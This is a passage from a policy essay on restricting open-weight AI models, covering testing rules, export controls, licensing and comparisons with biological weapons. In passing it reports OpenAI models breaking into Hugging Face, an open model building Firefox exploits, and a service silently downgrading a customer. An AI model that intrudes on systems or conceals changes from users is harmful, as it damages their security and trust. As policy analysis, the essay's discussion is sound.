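The result then depends on the pass mark. Suppose the government had set it at the hacking ability of the best closed models of July 2026. If open models are four to seven months behind, the leading ones would reach that level between November 2026 and February 2027. After that, every new leading open model would fail unless its developer removed the ability, and when Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro, it did not remove much. A pass mark that rose with the frontier would avoid this, but it would only briefly delay the release of models with any given level of ability.

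The critics are right that a strict, fixed test would eventually ban the most capable open models, and that Anthropic's own products could stay on sale. This is a good reason to suspect Anthropic's motives, but not to reject the test, which is meant to fail any model that could help a novice start a pandemic. Masnick's better argument is that American restrictions would guarantee that people build the next generation of software on foreign open models. Amodei answers that testing should apply everywhere, which is reasonable only if China agrees.

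### The August exemption

In June, Trump signed an executive order calling for a system to test advanced models before release. On 4 August, officials presented their plan to the companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the plan did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" and covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A company could therefore take its model outside the review by publishing the weights. Participation is voluntary, and Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the details.

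The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defended the exemption on the grounds that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, so putting both through the same checkpoint would create paperwork without protecting people equally. These differences are real, but they are a reason to test open models before release, because only a test at that stage can keep the weights from spreading.

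A more practical defence is that the strongest open models are Chinese, and Moonshot was never likely to volunteer for a secret American test. But the government can test open weights without the developer's agreement, as the joint British and American tests of K3 showed, and a rule for American developers would at least cover American models. A commentary in Tech Policy Press takes what seems the most sensible position, that banning open models would be a terrible idea but their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

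Officials told companies at the August meeting that they might include open models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Neither that nor the ban discussed in July appears to have happened. Later that month the White House published a list of 15 critical technologies, and Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, noted that it omitted open models. AI safety was a prominent concern when Xi Jinping, China's leader, visited Washington in late September. Yet Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, complained that what to do about open models had received surprisingly little attention. Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open models rather than leave the field to China.

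The European Union's AI Act already sets binding rules for open models. It exempts them from some of the paperwork required of other general-purpose models, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. Developers of those models must assess and reduce the risks whether or not they release the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends going further, with several tiers of openness and a risk assessment to decide which tier a model belongs in.

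### China wants openness and control

On 17 July Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness". He next spoke about keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Some listeners concluded from the first remark that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risk, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks they overlooked the rest of the speech. In Webster's view, the Chinese government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

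The Chinese government can stop a Chinese company from posting weights, so Webster infers that officials found the risks of Kimi K3 and its predecessors acceptable. Open models have benefited China by putting its technology into workflows around the world and undercutting expensive American products. They also suit a country short of chips, because the people who download a model pay for the computers that run it.

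Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change Beijing's mind. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of Chinese people online has to get through identity checks and surveillance, and a capable model doesn't help much with that. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to change it. If he is right, the hacking tests of K3 reassured Beijing as well as Washington, and a Chinese open model as good as Mythos Preview might not.

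There were signs of caution even in July. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, officials had discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* says companies reportedly warned that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad.

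On 16 October, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. It would ban the export of some, including the core technology of large models trained on the country's key sensitive data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Few models meant for the public are likely to fall under the ban. Other technologies would need a licence. The commerce ministry gave the misuse of AI as one reason, and mentioned systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

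The draft does not cover anything already public, so it can't apply to Kimi K3. It would simplify licensing for exports of open-source technology, which suggests that a developer might need permission before posting a new model that contains a restricted technology, although the final rules could say otherwise. It also does not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps, a kind of use that the American order of June had treated as an export. Under the Chinese draft, a company could avoid licensing by keeping its weights in China and selling access to them.

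### Closing a model to make money

The draft was a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its long-standing support for open models, according to *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October commentary from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Chinese companies may close their models without being told to. Alibaba's open Qwen models are among the most widely used in the world, but Bloomberg reported that in mid-November the company launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, without releasing the weights.

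The commercial reason is a financial version of the argument from cheap copying. A developer pays for the training, but once the weights are public, any cloud company can sell the same model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) notes that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. If a rival can run Kimi K3 for 30 cents per million tokens, Moonshot can't charge much more, however much it spent on development, unless its licence keeps the rival out.

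Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the next frontier model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. Ball's claim is plausible for a company that sells only its model, but weaker for one like Alibaba, which can give a model away and make money from the cloud services people buy to run it. If he is right, people who want AI to slow down have a reason to support open weights, which they usually oppose.

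American laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving them the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. In return, they would release capable open models on a predictable schedule, provided each one first passed an independent risk evaluation.

Withholding a model's weights for commercial reasons keeps them from outsiders just as well as withholding them for safety. But the company has promised nothing, and it may open the next model if it starts losing customers. One company's decision also delays little by itself. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks before Qwen4-Max came out.

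### What a law can reach after publication

An export licence is useless once the weights are public. American export rules generally don't cover published information, and a foreign user who already has the file needs nothing from its developer. Orders to take the file down are only slightly more effective, as Meta found when Llama leaked. Mistral once released a model through BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users, so there is no central operator for a court to order to remove them.

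Law-abiding users such as hospitals would obey a ban on domestic use, but criminals would not. Sanctions can't recall a released model either, though they might make its developer more cautious about releasing the next one.

Governments still have some control over the computers that run open models. Kimi K3, for example, ran on 32 rented chips at $64 an hour. Truth on the Market argues that the firms providing access to models are often in the best position to deal with misuse. A law could require these firms to check who their customers are and cut off those who attack people. This would catch some criminals, but a five-hour job is easy to miss, and a host in another country might not check its customers. Providers would also have to monitor their users, which many users of open models wanted to avoid. And the method will become less effective as smaller models improve, because people can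 run those on a laptop without renting chips.

Controls on chips can also limit how many copies a foreign government runs and how fast its companies train new models. Khawam thinks export controls can still help if they apply at the right chokepoints. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November on remote access, which concerns Chinese companies that use advanced chips over the internet instead of importing them. Such a rule does nothing about K3, but it might delay its successors.

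### Would a licence to publish be constitutional?

Few measures work after weights are posted, so the strongest one is to require permission before anyone posts them. In the United States, that requirement may conflict with the First Amendment. Daniel Bernstein won his case in the 1990s by persuading judges that source code is speech, but nobody knows whether weights are too. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech.

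Weights could count as speech because posting them is a kind of publishing and researchers study them to learn how models work, although almost everyone who downloads them just wants to run the model. Even if a court ruled that weights are speech, that might not help the developer much. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. The government could make the same argument about a model that writes cyberattacks.

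As a foreign company operating abroad, Moonshot could not claim First Amendment rights, but Americans who wanted its models perhaps could. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from overseas only to people who asked for it.

The same year, the court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films because it did not guarantee a quick decision and a prompt hearing before a judge. Vagle's advice seems right for this reason. A licensing office with clear criteria, a deadline and a judge who could overrule it would have a fair chance of surviving in court, even if weights were ruled to be speech. August's review probably would not survive if the government made it compulsory, extended it to open weights and kept the criteria secret.

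## Where the comparison with model weights holds and where it fails

An office that licensed model weights would need a way to decide which ones to refuse. Several people have suggested biological weapons as a precedent for dangerous technologies in general, an idea older than the argument about weights.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about the dangers of robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He wanted scientists to give up some of this research, and his example was the American decision of 1969. Joy thought the United States had realised that biological weapons took an enormous effort to create but that rogue nations or terrorists could then "easily" duplicate them. This is almost exactly Meselson's argument, though the official papers suggest that it had little to do with Nixon's decision. A few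 months later, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) disagreed with Joy in *Promise and Peril*, arguing that these technologies were inevitable and that people should rely on ethical guidelines and oversight.

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), signed by more than 34,000 people, asks for a ban on offensive weapons that pick their own targets beyond meaningful human control. It argues that these weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no costly or scarce raw materials, so every major military power could mass-produce them, and terrorists and dictators would soon buy them on the black market. This argument fits model weights better than autonomous weapons, because weights can be copied without a factory, while rifles and drones have to be manufactured. The letter also compares AI researchers to chemists and biologists, most of whom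 don't want to build weapons, but the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people despite that reluctance.

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the same institute, extended the comparison to AI as a whole in *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One* (2023). She calls biological weapons "uncontrollable, yet highly accessible" and supports a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, to give regulators time. Her most persuasive point is that banning the weapons did not stop biologists from developing vaccines.

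The hardest part of the comparison to carry over to AI is giving up a harmful product while keeping a useful one. A government can renounce anthrax bombs and keep vaccines because they are different products, but the same model file may be able to both repair a hospital's software and attack it.

The other cases differ from model weights in other ways:

| | US biological weapons | Cipher discoveries | Apple's unlocking tool | EternalBlue | Gene drives | Mirror bacteria | Frontier model weights |
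|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying cost | About $10 million for a simple plant | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, but tied to one phone | Almost nothing | Nothing after release | Nothing after escape | About $100 for a drive |
| Skill needed to use a copy | Probably years of team practice | Some programming | Little | Some hacking | None after release | None after escape | Enough to rent and run chips |
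| Counterfactual delay | Unknown | 3 months to 16 years | 2 to 4 weeks for that phone | Unknown, perhaps years | A year or less | 10 to 30 years | Weeks to 7 months, longer if all leaders stop |
| Benefit given up | Almost none | Credit and wider use | Police access to phones | None, as the NSA kept it | Unlimited spread | Small so far | Large |
| Capable makers | Many, for crude weapons | A few dozen researchers | Apple alone | Unknown | Several laboratories | None yet | At least three leaders and several followers |
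| Remedy after a leak | Slow vaccines and drugs | New ciphers | Updates for phones in use | A patch, where installed | No recall | Almost none | No recall, but patches against some attacks |
| Means of verification | No inspections | None | Apple's word | Secret government review | DNA tests after a release | Funders' rules | Posting is visible, secret training is not |
| Outcome | US stopped, Soviet Union expanded | Outsiders published them | FBI got in another way | Stolen and used worldwide | No self-spreading release by end of 2025 | No known attempt, no binding ban | Leaders withhold, followers post |

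EternalBlue is the closest match for model weights. It was easy to copy, impossible to recall and very useful to the NSA, which kept it. The people who did renounce a technology all gave up something less valuable to them than a frontier model is to its developer.

### More reliable than a germ

Weights fit the premises about copying better than biological weapons did. A copied file contains the same numbers as the original, and a computer can check this. A culture of germs can die, weaken or turn out to be the wrong strain. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, grew anthrax from a vaccine strain that was harmless to people.

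The weights also contain much of the skill needed to do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai. The model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. The FBI paid $900,000 in 2016 for a way into one kind of phone, although its contractor had to find the flaws without a fix to point to them.

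*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all the defences Amodei recommends would fail for open models, because they depend on attackers not having the weights.

But a copied model goes out of date. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recalls objecting to OpenAI's original plan to be open. He and others had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone with a copy become a frontier laboratory. In fact, people with the weights can use a model but can't do much to improve it. This slightly understates what fine-tuning can do, but building a better model still takes an enormous number of chips.

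Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The scarcity of chips elsewhere therefore limits large-scale use of copied model weights, but renting chips for an afternoon may be enough to get instructions for making a pathogen.

### Posting a finished model

The first three premises of the argument are easily met when a developer is deciding whether to post a model's weights. The model cost a great deal to develop, copying it costs almost nothing, and the developer would hand out the copies itself. It is harder to tell whether the harm from many people having the weights exceeds the gain (premise 4) and whether others would soon have released something as good (premise 5).

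So far, the harm from hacking seems smaller than many people feared. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in autumn 2026 that if Anthropic had accidentally posted Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level, and little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.ai posted its weights.

A wave of serious software flaws that people called "Black October" then followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his claim but is nervous about it. He doubts that "fine" is the right word for a forced and expensive change in how everyone maintains software. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox attack, for instance, a criminal would have to get people to visit a website.

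A bigger problem with his comparison is that defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws for months before GLM-5.3 was available. If the open model did little damage in September, that may be because Anthropic restricted the closed one in April. A quiet month after a delayed release is some evidence that the delayed release was safe, but it doesn't show that an immediate release would have been safe.

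Biology is harder to judge because an attack that kills many people may come with little warning. Alexander expects some warning. He thinks AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that the first small attack will frighten governments into acting. He would therefore save his political capital for other dangers. The main weakness of this plan, which he acknowledges in Astral Codex Ten, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that no attack may happen between those two points. Another weakness is that a ban after the first attack would stop the next release but leave the model that helped the attacker on thousands of computers. The plan therefore works only if people react while the danger from models already in circulation is tolerable.

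The benefits given up are also large, which was not true of biological weapons. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites evidence that American firms are moving work to Chinese models to save money. One developer estimated that an hour of AI-assisted programming cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. Part of that saving would remain if DeepSeek kept its weights closed and sold the same service at the same price. Estimates of what openness itself adds are much scarcer, and *Beyond the Binary* finds few studies of the economic effects. It reports nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the programming site GitHub in 2024, about twice as many as a year before, but this shows that people like open models and doesn't measure how much they benefit.

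Defenders need open models as well. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked a commercial frontier model for help, but its safeguards interfered. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says a Chinese open model then dealt with the problem. ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* concludes that open models should be the foundation of cyber defence, because the best systems are either unreleased or available only to pre-approved organisations.

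This is a real drawback of withholding weights, but developers can reduce it by approving more defenders before an emergency. The incident is also weaker support for publishing the weights of frontier models than it seems, because an open model already in circulation was good enough for Hugging Face.

### The power of those who keep the weights

When the United States gave up biological weapons, it destroyed its own stocks. A company that declines to post its weights still uses the model and sells access to it. This is closer to what the NSA did with EternalBlue, which it kept secret and used. Withholding weights can therefore make their owner more powerful, unlike giving up a weapon.

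The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises this objection to restricted releases and export controls. One of its examples is Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that Anthropic released on 9 June. When a customer appeared to be trying to distil the model, the service switched them to a weaker one without telling them. Researchers were angry, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. The developer of an open model can't do this to someone running it on their own machines. The American export order that followed showed other countries that they could lose access to American models overnight.

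Alexander describes the choice as between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". The computer scientist Yoav Artzi also thinks that many different models could make power less concentrated, but is suspicious, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, of some of the companies that say so. Nvidia, for example, benefits when many customers train models and none is strong enough to design its own chips.

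This is a good objection to keeping weights secret forever. But the Stimson Center also objects that open models will catch up in a few months anyway, and the two objections are hard to reconcile. If an open equivalent of Mythos will exist within a year, withholding Mythos gives Anthropic an advantage for at most a year.

A short lead could still matter. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that a small initial lead in AI might compound into a much larger one. If so, posting the weights would give outsiders some of the leader's ability, but not its chips, staff or next model. Someone worried about concentrated power should therefore also want competing suppliers and public oversight of the largest data centres. Posting older models on a schedule would also help by limiting how long any company could keep a given ability to itself.

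None of this counts against deciding not to train a model. If nobody has the weights, nobody can use them to dominate others. The danger is that one company stops and a worse one carries on.

### Four to seven months

In July, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models, and later estimates are close to the top of that range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, compares GLM-5.3 with closed models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

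With a fixed benefit of 10 and a gap of this length, withholding weights made sense under the inequality p × h × d > B only if the yearly harm exceeded 17 to 30 units. But treating the benefit as fixed overstates the benefit of posting them. If somebody else will post an equally good model in five months, posting now gives hospitals and researchers only five extra months of use.

Let b be the benefit of open access per year. With p at 1, as for any open release, a developer who counts everybody's gains and losses should withhold the weights if

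h × d > b × d

The delay cancels out, leaving h > b.

Suppose b is 10 and h is 4. Posting four months early does 3.3 units of good and 1.3 of harm, and posting seven months early does 5.8 and 2.3, so posting is better in both cases. If h is 40, the harm rises to 13.3 and 23.3, and withholding is better in both. So a short delay makes the decision less important, but it doesn't determine which choice is right. If withholding is pointless because others will catch up soon, then there is little point in posting either.

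The company's own benefit may not shrink in the same way, since being first can win customers who stay for years. This may be partly why people inside the company find "someone else will post it anyway" more convincing than everyone else should.

The delay can also prevent harm permanently if defenders use it to secure vulnerable machines. If the number of vulnerable machines halves every three months, as assumed earlier, and harm falls in proportion, attackers who get the model after four to seven months can do 60–80% less total damage than if they had it on the first day. This calculation, which does not apply to pathogens, assumes that defenders have good closed models in the meantime and work just as quickly without the pressure of an attack.

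Even some critics of restrictions accept this kind of delay. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert calls it a "total blessing" that open models take 6 to 18 months to reproduce what a closed laboratory can do. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but wants governments to spend more on repairing software. It criticizes the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks it is already too late to restrict these abilities to well-meaning users. He is probably right about any particular ability after a year or so, but the months before then are worth having if people spend them repairing software.

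### A gap that depends on who releases what

The gap of four to seven months results from developers' choices rather than a natural rate at which abilities become public. Raschka finds that the flagship open models since 2024 were 64 to 175 days behind when their weights came out, and some of that variation depends on individual companies.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, led the open models on 3 December, 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro closed, the gap that day would have been at most 177 days. It would have been smaller if some other open model fell between the two. One company's decision therefore accounts for up to

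177 − 93 = 84 days

of the difference.

Moonshot can't fairly cite the short gap as evidence that its releases make no difference, because those releases help keep the gap short. Other open developers could use the same excuse, but if they all stopped releasing weights, the public would have to wait much longer.

A closed developer has better grounds for using the gap. If Anthropic wants to know how soon the public will get an open model like one of its own, and can't influence Moonshot, the usual gap is a reasonable guess. For Moonshot, the relevant delay, d, runs from its own release to the next open model that is equally good. Nobody had matched K3.1 Pro by 3 December, 29 days after Moonshot posted it, so d was at least 29 days in that case and may turn out to be several months.

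The measured gap also depends on when the closed companies start selling their models. If they keep a new model private for three months, open models will appear three months closer without having improved. A government that bases its rules on the measured gap should therefore also ask what unreleased models the companies have.

### Training a model at all

Premises 1 and 2 hold for training too. Premise 3, that the maker can't keep copies from others, is less certain for training than for posting. A company with good security might keep its weights from criminals and perhaps, with much more work, from intelligence services.

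A company that keeps its weights private may still let rivals copy some of the model's abilities by selling access to it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the firm Graphistry suspected Z.ai of making GLM-5.2 by distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which means training it on their outputs. Z.ai did not respond, and the suspicion may be wrong. If it is right, the American companies helped Z.ai catch up. When a leading company says that others would have had the same abilities in six months anyway, that estimate may depend on the others learning from its model.

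Premise 4 is harder to satisfy than it was for posting, because the developer gives up the whole model, not just the extra benefit of openness. The developer loses its revenue, and the public loses whatever good the model would have done until someone else builds one.

Premise 5 mostly fails for a single company and may hold for all of them together. Take the invented values p = 0.5 and B = 10 again, and suppose one company's rivals are three weeks behind it. It should give up the model only if the yearly harm after a leak would exceed

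10 / (0.5 × 3/52) ≈ 347

Now suppose three leading companies stop together, giving up 30 units between them, and that the followers, with nobody to learn from, need three years. The break-even harm becomes

30 / (0.5 × 3) = 20

The three-year figure is a guess, but the two results differ so much that the conclusion would hold even if the guess were far off. Stopping achieves almost nothing unless others stop too, in which case it might achieve a lot.

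AI Impacts gives some reasons to think a joint halt could last. Only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of making AI chips, so few people would have to agree. Training the leading models also takes a lot of computing, which is expensive and fairly easy to track. Better algorithms would gradually reduce the computing needed, but AI Impacts expects that progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talented people moved to other industries. This seems plausible for companies with investors to satisfy, but less so for a government that badly wants the technology and is willing to pay for secret research, as the Soviet government was.

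A company can also give up part of a model by leaving dangerous material out of its training. This loses much less of the benefit, so it can be worthwhile even when the delay is short. It suits biology better than hacking, for the reasons Moonshot's experiment suggests. It would also bring the comparison with biological weapons closer to what Javorsky wanted, which was to give up the weapon but keep the medicine.

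### Whether restraint would influence rivals

If stopping together is much better than stopping alone, it matters whether one developer's restraint can persuade the others to stop. The American example did not persuade the Soviet Union. Patell and Guest study the related problem of how the United States could convince other countries that it won't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it becomes able to. They set aside the option of not building such AI, but much of their analysis applies to it.

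Patell and Guest distinguish promises by what a government gives up and when. A government can commit itself publicly, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. It can also spend resources immediately, as armies do when they mobilise troops. They think immediate spending is a poor way to show restraint, because an aggressive country would willingly do the same. Such a country has even more to gain from being left alone until it is strong enough to attack.

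Reputation is not a much better constraint. A country with overwhelming power might not care what others thought of it, and a promise from today's president is weak evidence of what a future president would do with a far more powerful weapon.

The more promising methods impose a heavy loss on a country that breaks its promise, or make breaking it impossible. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could put a large number of AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest admit that this is far outside normal national security policy, and that a country with powerful enough AI might take the chips back.

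Something similar could support a promise not to train a model, and chips would be much better evidence than weights. In the early 1970s the United States let reporters watch it destroy its biological weapons, but Soviet officials still told their scientists that a secret programme continued. A company that deletes a model in front of reporters proves even less, because it may have kept a copy on a hundred-dollar drive. Cheap copying is a reason to renounce a model, but it also makes the renunciation very hard to prove once the model exists.

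That is another reason to stop before training, because the rival then has to check for large data centres instead of small files. Patell and Guest explain that an adversary would still need to know both that the AI systems it has heard of are harmless and that there are no dangerous ones it hasn't heard of. Ruling out secret systems might mean keeping track of most of the large computers in the country. Inspecting a known model isn't enough either, because its owner could cheaply remove its safeguards after the inspectors leave.

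A single company faces a further difficulty, because foreign governments may not distinguish between it and its country. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated Google DeepMind's successes as a sign of American state power. If other governments still think this way, Anthropic's restraint won't reassure the Chinese government while OpenAI and Google keep training models.

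Rivals don't have to be certain, though. They may doubt that AI could give anyone overwhelming power, that the United States will gain it first, or that it would abuse its position. Patell and Guest argue that a fairly modest reassurance may be enough for a government that already has such doubts. If it can see that its rival has stopped, r falls, and the government has less reason to race.

Renunciation works only on people who are building AI because they are afraid. Moonshot and Alibaba also need customers, and a promise from Washington doesn't change that. American companies that keep their weights closed may even encourage Chinese companies to publish theirs, by leaving them more of the market for open models.
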